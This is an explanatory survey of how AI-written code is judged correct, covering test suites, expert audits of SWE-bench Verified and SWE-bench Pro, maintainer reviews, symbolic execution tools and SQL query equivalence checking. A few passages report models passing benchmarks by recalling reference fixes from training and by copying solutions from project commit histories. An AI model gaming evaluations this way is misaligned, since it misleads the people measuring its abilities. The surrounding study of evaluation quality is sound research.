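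On a subset of 270 problems, suites of 50 random inputs caught 81% of the wrong programs, but they caught every wrong program on only 17% of the problems. For suites made with EvalPlus's method of mutating inputs, the figures were 71% and 15%.

More random tests brought smaller and smaller gains. Ma and colleagues explain this by the overlap between tests, since many of them expose the same mistakes. If the average correlation between tests is ρ, then n tests are worth about

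n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing an error and ρ is 0.05, even unlimited tests are worth only 20 independent ones, which gives a detection rate of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The formula is an approximation. With independent draws, any mistake that the generator can trigger at all would eventually come to light, so a lasting plateau suggests that the generator almost never produces certain inputs.

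The paper's own method, SAGA, gives a language model correct human solutions, plus wrong submissions each paired with the same person's later fix. The model identifies inputs that are likely to expose errors and writes scripts to generate them. With 50 tests, SAGA caught 91% of the wrong programs, and on 33% of the problems it caught all of them. When the model saw only correct solutions, those figures fell to 88% and 26%.

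People wrote all these wrong programs. Ma and colleagues found that models' mistakes resemble one another more than people's do, so the percentages may not apply to model-written candidates. Neither measure counts false rejections.

Lu and colleagues measured both errors with SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of 619 repository tasks. It contains 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches written by coding agents. An agent writes tests for an issue, and the benchmark runs them on the original code, the reference patch and every collected patch. The last column below gives the share of tasks on which the agent's tests reproduced the issue and classified every patch correctly.

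| Test writer | Reproduces the issue | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

A suite reproduces the issue if it is fail-to-pass, the criterion earlier benchmarks used to judge generated tests. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected more incorrect patches than any other model's, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. The differences among the top three in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

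That column sets a very demanding standard. Tasks have 133 patches on average, and a suite with an independent 99% chance of judging each patch correctly would get all 133 right only about a quarter of the time. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks whose issues most test writers could easily reproduce, so the scores are for difficult cases.

The labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from each task's official tests, which can be wrong. In a task from the web server Caddy, one generated suite ignored the order of a list of network addresses, although the official tests check it. The suite also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. It lost credit for both choices, even though the issue doesn't specify the order or the error.

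Lu and colleagues screened out tasks with weak official tests, but some patches labelled correct are probably still wrong, and a suite that rejects those loses credit unfairly. Mislabelled patches can't explain all of GPT-5.6-sol's low acceptance rate. Even if a fifth of the "correct" patches were wrong, as SWE-ABS found for SWE-bench Verified, a perfect suite would still accept 80% of them. Most of the gap must come from over-strict tests or runs that produced no usable result.

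## What expert reviewers find in tests and in accepted code

Developers usually write a project's tests to check their own fix. The tests may therefore depend on the function names they chose or on related bugs they fixed at the same time, which a model that sees only the issue doesn't know about. Running the reference won't expose this problem, because it passes its own tests, and coverage and mutation scores only help to find wrong programs that the tests let through. To find tests that reject correct code, someone has to read the issue and the tests and think of other valid solutions.

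### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These were the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and if one of them reported a problem, another team checked it. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 tasks. Most of the flaws were of two kinds:

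- **Narrow tests** (35.5% of the audited tasks) require implementation details that the description doesn't mention.
- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for functionality that the description doesn't ask for.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. The issue is a request for Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to use type hints, so that a value declared as `a: str = None` appears as a string. The developers' fix includes a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file imports that function by name. A candidate that does the same work in a function called `read_type_hint` causes an import error before any test in the file runs.

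The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a root in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` because 0^5 and 289 are both divisible by 17. The developers' pull request fixed this bug and two other reported issues with the same function. The benchmark runs the tests for all three fixes but shows the model only one of the issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

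The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and flawed tests can make a task difficult. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share is higher if some of the other 362 tasks have narrow tests that happen to accept the solutions o3 usually writes.

An independent estimate from eight months earlier was lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They were deliberately strict, and counted one task as invalid because the issue reports a failure with negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes. Strictness therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI's figure is higher. OpenAI's use of six or more reviewers per task may explain some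 of the difference, because each additional reviewer may notice a flaw the others missed.

All 138 tasks had also passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, in which three developers rated each task and none reported a serious problem. The developers could see the import of `get_annotation`, but a reviewer who already knows the reference solution can easily miss that a test depends on a name from that solution.

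### How contamination hides a false rejection

A model that saw the reference during training can satisfy a narrow test from memory. In django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

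An unfair test can look fair when a model passes it by remembering the fix. An auditor who selects tasks that a model fails, as OpenAI did with o3, will not examine a task that the model solves from memory. The test still rejects correct patches from models that don't remember the fix, so a model that does remember it can score higher than an equally capable one.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without knowledge of the reference, a model given only the issue and the code could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining improvement would have required remembering or guessing the developers' choices.

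### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and 731 of them are public. The best models' pass rate on those rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the public tasks:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
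2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the repository and run its tests. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731).
3. Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a first opinion from the description, tests and reference before they could look at the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

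OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories. Overly strict tests are what it had previously called narrow tests. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, in which the task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

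Underspecified prompts are the same problem that OpenAI earlier called "wide tests". The new term places the fault in the description instead of the test, but changing either would solve the problem. For the SymPy task, the benchmark's maintainers could describe the other two bugs or remove the tests for them.

The engineers and the agents agreed on the category in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents for 4.1%. Low-coverage tests are probably harder to find than overly strict ones, because a missing test doesn't produce an error message in the log of a failed attempt. The filter has the same weakness, since it relied partly on traces of failed attempts. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share of tasks with low-coverage tests may be higher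 than either percentage.

The engineers counted about 180 tasks whose main flaw was something other than low coverage, and most such flaws work against a correct solution. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means that it solved about 587 tasks. Only about 551 tasks fall outside the 180, so it must have passed at least 36 of the 180. A correct patch can satisfy a strict test by luck, but a model can also pass by copying the solution. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

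A comparison by Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, also suggests that false rejection is a larger problem than false acceptance on SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches were correct. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, and the figures depend on the judge's accuracy.

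OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro without naming a replacement. It called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because tests from a pull request often check for one particular change instead of defining what every valid solution must do.

### Maintainers and patches that pass

Experts can also look for false acceptances by reading patches that passed. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes an early review of 251 patches written by an agent based on GPT-4. Of these, 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests, and another 14.74% were only partly correct.

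METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project's code, would accept such patches. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human patches. The patches covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

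The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects from when the issue was open. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, though they may have recognised some. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR also told them not to penalise a patch for lacking new tests.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of the noise in the reviews and divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% would become 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

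The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so a 34% acceptance rate could become about 43% to 63% after adjustment. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The baseline may also be too high if the maintainers recognised some human patches as already merged into their project, which would make the models look worse.

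METR divided the refusals into three groups: failures of core functionality, breakage of other code and poor code quality. Only the first two mean that a patch behaves wrongly. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that maintainers refused only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

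Many of the refusals in METR's study were about quality, so its result doesn't mean that half of all passing patches are functionally wrong. Methods that test only behaviour give lower figures. PatchDiff's estimate was 11%, and SWE-ABS rejected about 20%.

METR also checked whether the maintainers were rejecting patches that needed only a little more work. When it counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the results were similar. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of producing acceptable patches. It suggests that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

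The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of the issues. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that most of the difficult tasks have flawed tests, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and not random.

### FrontierCode

METR's approach needs a maintainer to review every new patch. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance so that software could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects.

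Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them, and others concern quality and would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check behaviour, a language model judges style and design, and other checks limit which files a patch may change. If the model being graded wrote any tests, the grader also runs them on the original code, where they should fail.

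To avoid narrow tests, FrontierCode can use a language model to adapt the tests to the names and wording in a candidate. For pylint-4551, it could replace `get_annotation` with the candidate's own function name and run the same checks on the diagrams. But a careless adaptation could remove the check that a wrong patch would have failed.

Each task's author also tests its grading by writing a wrong or incomplete solution, which should fail, and a correct solution that differs from the reference, which should pass. The correct alternative would expose a test that is too narrow, which running the reference can never do.

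Some blockers don't affect current behaviour. In one C++ task, the model has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output matches the reference's, but the patch fails because the warning would be split if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text. An evaluator checking whether the patch behaves like the reference should accept it, although a maintainer has good reason to refuse it.

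Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 55% more projects and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. At launch, the eight models that Cognition compared scored between 17.7% and 45.5%, with Claude Opus 5.5 the highest, whereas they had all scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version. A patch that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points for quality, and a patch can score zero because of its style, so the scores don't show how many patches a maintainer would merge or how many were functionally wrong.

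The new version puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting correctness requirements that a developer could infer from the request and the existing code. If an issue reports a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, the model should fix both. Tests for such requirements resemble the wide tests that OpenAI's reviewers criticised. The difference is whether a developer could reasonably have inferred the requirement. If a user reports that a leap-year function gets 2000 wrong, a hidden test for 2400 is fair because the same rule covers both years, but a hidden test for an unrelated date function is not. Brand and Denain's example of negative minutes is a borderline case, and Cognition might well have counted that test as fair.

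Expert review also led Cognition to change the references. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found subtle edge cases in the original solutions, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one.

### Disagreement and cost

Each patch in METR's main comparison had only one reviewer, so we can't tell from the study how often two maintainers would agree. The adjusted gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so we can't separate that person's standards from the project's. Seeing several patches for the same issue did not make the maintainers noticeably harsher or more lenient.

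When several experts review the same task, the rule for combining their opinions matters. If each reviewer had an independent 5% chance of reporting a serious flaw in a sound task, the chance that at least one would do so is 14% with three reviewers and 26% with six. In 2024, OpenAI removed any task that drew a single serious complaint. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had a second team check each complaint first.

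Even tests that experts have already corrected can still be disputed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked the verdicts of the stronger SWE-ABS tests on 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and changed 11 of them. Seven patches went from wrong to correct because the test they failed required an unstated detail, such as a function name or the text of a message, and one because the test was broken. Three went from correct to wrong because they mishandled an input that no test covered.

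That left 55 patches labelled wrong. For 32 of them, a language model judged that the issue may not require the behaviour that the failed test checks. This evidence is limited because it relies on a model's judgements and covers only one web framework, but it suggests that SWE-ABS's 20% includes many patches that a reasonable reviewer could accept.

These reviews took a lot of skilled work:

| Review | Material | Expert work |
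|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified screening, 2024 | 1,699 tasks | 3 developers per task, about 5,100 reviews |
| SWE-bench Verified audit, 2026 | 138 tasks | 6 or more engineers per task, at least 828 reviews |
| SWE-bench Pro audit, 2026 | 286 flagged tasks | 5 engineers per task, 1,430 reviews |
| METR, 2026 | 343 patches | 1 maintainer per patch |
| FrontierCode, first version | 150 tasks | over 40 hours per task, at least 6,000 hours |

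Work on a task's tests or criteria improves the evaluation of every later patch, whereas a maintainer's verdict applies to only one. Language models can review individual patches far more cheaply than maintainers can. Shen and colleagues paid about 9 cents per review for Claude Opus 5.5 and half a cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but both models accepted many of the patches labelled as incorrect.

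## Symbolic execution: searching program paths for a difference

Tests and reviewers can miss a mistake when nobody thinks of an input that exposes it. Symbolic execution derives such inputs from the code. A tool runs the program on an unknown, such as a year y, instead of a particular value like 1900. Wherever the program branches on y, the tool follows each branch separately and records what must be true of y to reach it. The conditions recorded along one path through the program make up that path's path condition.

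### Solving for a leap year

The leap-year reference has four paths, and candidate A, which lacks the rule for 400, has three:

| Program | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | y % 4 ≠ 0 | False |
| Reference | y % 4 = 0, y % 100 ≠ 0 | True |
| Reference | y % 4 = 0, y % 100 = 0, y % 400 = 0 | True |
| Reference | y % 4 = 0, y % 100 = 0, y % 400 ≠ 0 | False |
| Candidate A | y % 4 ≠ 0 | False |
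| Candidate A | y % 4 = 0, y % 100 ≠ 0 | True |
| Candidate A | y % 4 = 0, y % 100 = 0 | False |

Suppose the evaluator wants a year for which the reference returns True and the candidate returns False. Each program has two paths with the required result, which makes four combinations. Three of them contradict themselves, for example by requiring that y both is and isn't divisible by 100. If the permitted years are 1 to 10,000, the fourth is

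1 ≤ y ≤ 10,000 and y % 4 = 0 and y % 100 = 0 and y % 400 = 0.

The tool passes this formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines a search over true and false values with rules for particular kinds of data, such as integers or bits. The solver can treat y % 400 = 0 as y = 400q for some whole number q, try q = 1 and return the year 400. Random testing needed about 1,200 draws for a 95% chance of catching this mistake.

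The evaluator must also check the opposite case, where the reference returns False and the candidate returns True. Both combinations are contradictory, so candidate A never accepts a year that the reference rejects. If the permitted years were 1901 to 1999, y = 400q would have no solution either, and the solver would have proved the two programs equivalent on that range.

### CrossHair

CrossHair is a symbolic execution tool for Python that uses the SMT solver Z3. According to its documentation page *How Does It Work?*, CrossHair calls the function with a stand-in object that behaves like an integer but holds a formula. When Python reaches an `if` that depends on the object, CrossHair uses Z3 to check which outcomes are possible. If both are, it picks one at random and adds that choice to the path condition. It can pick the other on a later run.

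Its `diffbehavior` command compares two functions. CrossHair's *The Details* gives two ways to remove item `i` from a list:

```python
def cut1(a, i):
    a[i:i+1] = []

def cut2(a, i):
    a[:] = a[:i] + a[i+1:]
```

CrossHair finds that the two functions differ when the list is `[9, 0]` and `i` is −1, which in Python means the last item. The first leaves the list unchanged, and the second turns it into `[9, 9, 0]`. Neither function returns anything, so CrossHair has to compare the lists after the call to find the difference.

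### Where the search gets stuck

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, a problem called path explosion. A function with 20 independent `if` statements has over a million paths, and one with 40 has over a trillion. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) names loops and function calls as the main sources of path explosion. If the input determines how many times a loop runs, each possible number of iterations is a separate path, and there may be infinitely many.

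Most tools therefore stop after some number of loop iterations and miss any difference that appears only later, such as the one in the earlier candidate that adds up only the first eight numbers in a list.

*Faultless*, Dramko and colleagues' tool for decompiled C code, instead tries to match each loop in one program with a loop in the other. If memory is the same when both loops start, and each pair of corresponding iterations changes it in the same way, the loops are equivalent for any number of iterations. The tool can't match programs that organise the work differently, so it would probably fail to prove that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n is equivalent to the formula n(n + 1)/2.

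Some operations are hard for a solver even on a single path. If a program compares the cryptographic hash of a password with a stored value, finding an input that matches would mean breaking the hash function. Trigonometric functions, text of unlimited length and calls to libraries whose code the tool can't analyse are also hard. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) points out that if the solver runs out of time, the tool has to abandon the path even if some input would reach it.

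Concolic testing, which mixes concrete and symbolic execution, gets around some of these obstacles. The tool runs the program on an actual input while collecting the path condition. When an expression is too hard to handle symbolically, the tool can use the expression's value from that run instead. The search can then continue, but only for that value.

### When "no difference found" is a proof

A search that finds no difference proves equivalence on the permitted inputs only if all of the following hold:

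- The tool explored every possible path through both programs, without stopping early because of a limit on time or loop turns.
- For every combination of paths, the solver showed that no permitted input gives different results. A time-out doesn't count.
- The tool's model of the programming language is accurate. CrossHair treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, for which 0.1 + 0.2 is exactly 0.3, whereas in Python it isn't. It therefore never claims to have confirmed a property over all paths when the input includes a symbolic floating-point number.
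- Both programs always terminate and give the same result each time they run on the same input. CrossHair assumes termination without checking it.

If any of these conditions fails, the result is closer to a passed test suite than to a proof. CrossHair's messages partly reflect this. After an incomplete search, it reports how many attempts it made without finding a difference and suggests trying for longer. After a complete search, it also prints "All paths exhausted, functions are likely the same!" Functions that take lists or strings of any length usually have too many paths for a complete search.

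The word "likely" is justified because CrossHair can report that it has exhausted all paths and still miss a difference. In an example from its discussion forum, two versions of a program each define an object with a method that changes a number, adding 2 in one version and 4 in the other. CrossHair misses this because it passes the same object to both versions, so both use the same method. Comparing the two methods directly reveals the difference. In another case on the forum, CrossHair reported exhausting all paths because a database library's error handling had intercepted its time-out signal.

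### ACCA: comparing short pieces of assembly code

In *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts*, Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues (2023) used symbolic execution to score models that write assembly code, in which each instruction performs a very small operation, such as copying a value between two processor registers. Their tool, ACCA, accepts a candidate whose text matches the reference and rejects one that isn't valid assembly code. Otherwise, it symbolically executes both programs from the same unknown starting state. It accepts the candidate if both programs have the same path conditions and the same final state, including the registers, the stack and the processor's status flags.

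Two of their examples show why they didn't rely on text similarity. Both scores below range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the text is more similar.

| Task | Reference | Candidate | Correct? | BLEU-4 | Edit distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy EAX into EDX | `mov EDX, EAX` | `push EAX`, `pop EDX` | Yes | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Clear EDX, then put 5 in its lowest byte | `xor EDX, EDX`, `mov DL, 5` | `xor EDX, EDX`, `mov BL, 5` | No | 0.65 | 0.96 |

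The first candidate copies the value through the stack, which has the same effect on EDX. The second differs from its reference by one letter, but BL is part of EBX, so EDX stays at 0.

Cotroneo and colleagues tested ACCA on 2,950 snippets from five models. It agreed with three human experts on about 93% of them, and its verdicts had an average correlation of 0.84 with theirs. The correlation was 0.69 for the best text-similarity score and 0.64 for ChatGPT when it compared each candidate with the reference. ACCA took an average of about 0.17 seconds per snippet according to the paper's summary, but 0.20 seconds according to its detailed results. Those results also give 0.43 seconds for the snippets that ACCA executed and about 20 seconds for a person.

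In about 99% of the disagreements, ACCA rejected code that the experts accepted. For the task "push zero into the stack", the reference clears register EDX and pushes its value, while one model's code does the same with EAX. Both put a zero on the stack, but ACCA rejects the candidate because it compares all registers. A better solver wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the choice of observable behaviour. ACCA also took 24 seconds to reject a candidate that differs from the reference only in the order of two jumps. Both programs jump to one label if a register contains 2 and to another if it doesn't.

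These results may not carry over to whole programs. Only 23% of the dataset's tasks need more than one line of code, and the longest have 18 instructions, so path explosion seldom arises. If a candidate has not finished after 100 steps, ACCA stops and counts it as wrong, which happened to 16 of the 2,950 snippets. Long programs with loops would reach that limit far more often, so ACCA would reject more correct ones. Longer programs would also leave more intermediate values in registers and on the stack, and harmless differences in those values would cause more false rejections.

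ACCA can also miss errors that depend on the surrounding program. If a snippet jumps to a label defined elsewhere, ACCA adds a substitute label that leads to the end. In one example, the reference decreases a counter and jumps back only if the counter isn't zero. The model's version always jumps, but ACCA accepted it. In a complete program, that mistake could cause an endless loop.

### Choosing among candidates with CrossHair

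In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply symbolic execution to a related problem. A model has written several candidates for a new task, there is no reference, and the user needs one program. Their method, SEP, assumes that correct programs tend to behave alike while wrong ones go wrong in different ways:

1. SEP discards candidates that fail the example inputs and outputs in the task description.
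2. It makes the first remaining candidate the representative of a group.
3. CrossHair compares each further candidate with the representatives of the existing groups, starting with the largest group. It has a limit of 15 seconds per condition and about 4 seconds per path.
4. If CrossHair finds no difference, the candidate joins that group. If it differs from every representative, it starts a new group.
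5. SEP returns the representative of the largest group.

One task asks for the largest product you can get by multiplying some of the numbers in a list. All ten candidates passed the examples in the description. CrossHair found that on the list `[0, 0, -1]` one candidate returns 1 and another returns 0, the correct answer. SEP sorted the candidates into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

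Cho and colleagues tested seven open models with up to 20 billion parameters. With ten candidates per task, SEP raised average accuracy on HumanEval+ from 75.4% for a single sample to 82.6%, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, from 56.5% to 64.7%. A perfect selector would have reached about 87% and 70%, so SEP achieved roughly three fifths of the possible gain.

Much of this came from filtering the candidates with the examples in the task descriptions. Without that filter, SEP's accuracy was about 78% and 61%. CodeT and SRank, two earlier methods that group candidates by their results on model-written tests, averaged slightly higher (about 79% to 80% and 61%). As the paper describes them, these methods start from all ten candidates without the filter, so SEP's lead over them isn't good evidence that symbolic execution groups programs better than tests do.

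SEP counts two programs as equivalent if CrossHair finds no counterexample within the time limit. ACCA does the opposite and rejects any program it can't finish checking. SEP's rule is reasonable for choosing a program, because a few misplaced candidates may not change which group is largest. It would be dangerous for certifying a candidate against a reference, because a wrong program could pass if it is too complicated to analyse in time. The rule also makes the groups depend on the order of comparison, because CrossHair may fail to separate A from B and B from C, yet find a difference between A and C.

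Cho and colleagues checked SEP's equivalence verdicts on pairs in which at least one program was correct according to the benchmarks' tests. On average, 88.4% of the verdicts were right. On LiveCodeBench with ten candidates, telling the solver which inputs the problem allows raised verdict accuracy from 72.1% to 86.6%, but accuracy in choosing a program hardly changed (64.6% and 64.7%). SEP's success at selection therefore doesn't show that its equivalence verdicts are reliable.

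SEP needs no further model calls once the candidates have been generated. With ten candidates per task, it took an average of 43 minutes to process 438 LiveCodeBench problems on an ordinary desktop processor, running many checks in parallel. The total computation was about 75 seconds per problem. Generating tests for CodeT took over 11 hours on a much more expensive graphics processor, though the time varied greatly between models.

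### Language models and hard-to-solve code

When a solver can't handle part of a program, a language model can write helper code for that part while the solver handles the rest. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) describes Gordian, which adds this technique to KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool for C.

One kind of helper finds the inputs that produce a given result. Suppose a program reaches a branch only if (a² + 6) % 97 is 42 and a is greater than 20. The model writes a function that tries the values from 0 to 96 and returns 6 and 91, the two that give 42. Of these, only 91 is greater than 20. Other helpers replace a difficult calculation with a simpler approximation, or restrict linked data structures to a few typical shapes.

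Gordian runs the original program on every input it finds, so a faulty helper can waste time but can't produce a false result. In a sample of 100 attempts to run code backwards, 45 produced an input that reached the intended branch, and in 22 the model's function was neither a valid inverse nor a usable approximation.

Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 small programs, each with a branch designed to be hard to reach. KLEE reached at most 21 of these branches and Gordian up to 50. ConcoLLMic, which uses a language model instead of a solver to reason about paths, reached up to 35. On a library of mathematical functions, ConcoLLMic ran at most 31% of the lines, compared with 70% for KLEE and up to 90% for Gordian.

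These experiments measured how much of a single program each tool could reach. An evaluator could use the same technique to compare two programs by adding a branch that runs only if their results differ. An input that reaches that branch would be a counterexample, but failing to find one wouldn't prove the programs equivalent, because Gordian's approximations can miss possible paths.

*ConcoLixir* (2026), a concolic testing tool for Python, uses model-written inputs to get past library calls and checks on hashes or encodings. On code the solver can already handle, these inputs can lower coverage by using up time at the start of the search.

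Charalambous and colleagues avoid analysing a function again at every call by having a model propose a contract, a partial description of what the function does. In their example, a function is supposed to make a box narrower and shorter. The old version leaves the height unchanged, the new version fixes this, and the code that calls the function uses only the width. The contract gives the new width but does not specify the height. A verifier checks the contract against the old function and then uses it in place of that function, so the comparison ignores the corrected height.

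The verifier rejects a wrong contract, and if a contract is too vague, the comparison may fail even though the programs agree. Neither mistake produces a false proof, although the guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions terminate. On EqBench-C, a collection of paired C programs, the checker gave no false proofs among the pairs it decided. It also found nine pairs that were wrongly labeled as equivalent in the collection.

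## Database queries: searching for a database that tells two queries apart

A database query takes a whole database as input, so a counterexample for two queries is a set of tables on which they return different results. An SMT solver can search for such tables. Researchers developed tools for comparing queries mainly to check that a query rewritten to run faster still returns the same results. These tools can also help evaluate text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard database language.

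### Execution accuracy

A text-to-SQL benchmark usually has a stored database and one human-written gold query for each question. The evaluator runs the gold query and the generated query on that database and accepts the generated one if the results match. The share of accepted queries is the system's execution accuracy. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, compares the results as sets of rows, so it ignores row order and duplicates. *UniQL* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that counts duplicates and checks the order when a query specifies one.

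Two different queries can return the same result on the stored database by chance. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BIRD, where a question asks for the college of a person called Katy with a particular major. One system's query leaves out the major and returns the college of every Katy. It passes because the stored database has no Katy at a different college. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked the `DISTINCT` needed to remove duplicates, but the database happened to contain none.

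The first remedy was to run both queries on more databases. In 2020, Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein proposed generating a suite of test databases for this. Random data can still miss small differences, as Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026) point out in *SeQLean*. To distinguish `<` from `<=`, a database needs a row that is exactly on the boundary and satisfies all the query's other conditions.

### Solving for a database

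Klopfenstein and colleagues' tool, SpotIt, searches for a database on which the queries differ. It extends VeriEQL, a checker from 2024. They illustrate the method with a table `R` that has two columns, an ID and a date of birth, and these queries:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

Suppose the table has one row. The tool builds a formula in four steps:

1. It represents the row as (x₁, x₂), where both values are unknown integers.
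2. Each query can return at most one row. The tool writes x₃ for the ID in the first result and x₄ for the ID in the second, and adds a marker to each for "this row does not exist".
3. It describes what the queries do. If x₁ > 1, the first result row exists and x₃ = x₁. Otherwise the row does not exist. The second query has the same constraints with 2 in place of 1 and x₄ in place of x₃.
4. It requires the two results to differ.

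The solver returns x₁ = 2. On a table whose only ID is 2, the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing. No other ID tells the queries apart, because both return nothing for an ID of 1 or less and return the ID if it is 3 or more. The date of birth can be anything.

To match BIRD's scoring, SpotIt treats two results as equal if every row in each also appears in the other. Klopfenstein and colleagues also added operations on text and dates, which VeriEQL handled poorly. They represent a date as a separate year, month and day, and apply the full leap-year rule to February.

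SpotIt first allows one row per table, then two, and so on up to a chosen bound, so the counterexamples it finds are small enough for a person to read. If it reaches the bound without finding one, the queries are equivalent on all databases up to that size, provided the solver's model of SQL is accurate.

The model isn't always accurate, so SpotIt runs both queries on each counterexample in SQLite, a real database engine. In one false alarm, the queries selected the author of the most-viewed post, but every view count in the counterexample was missing, so the posts were tied and VeriEQL ordered them differently from SQLite. Depending on the text-to-SQL system, between 93.3% and 96.2% of SpotIt's counterexamples proved genuine.

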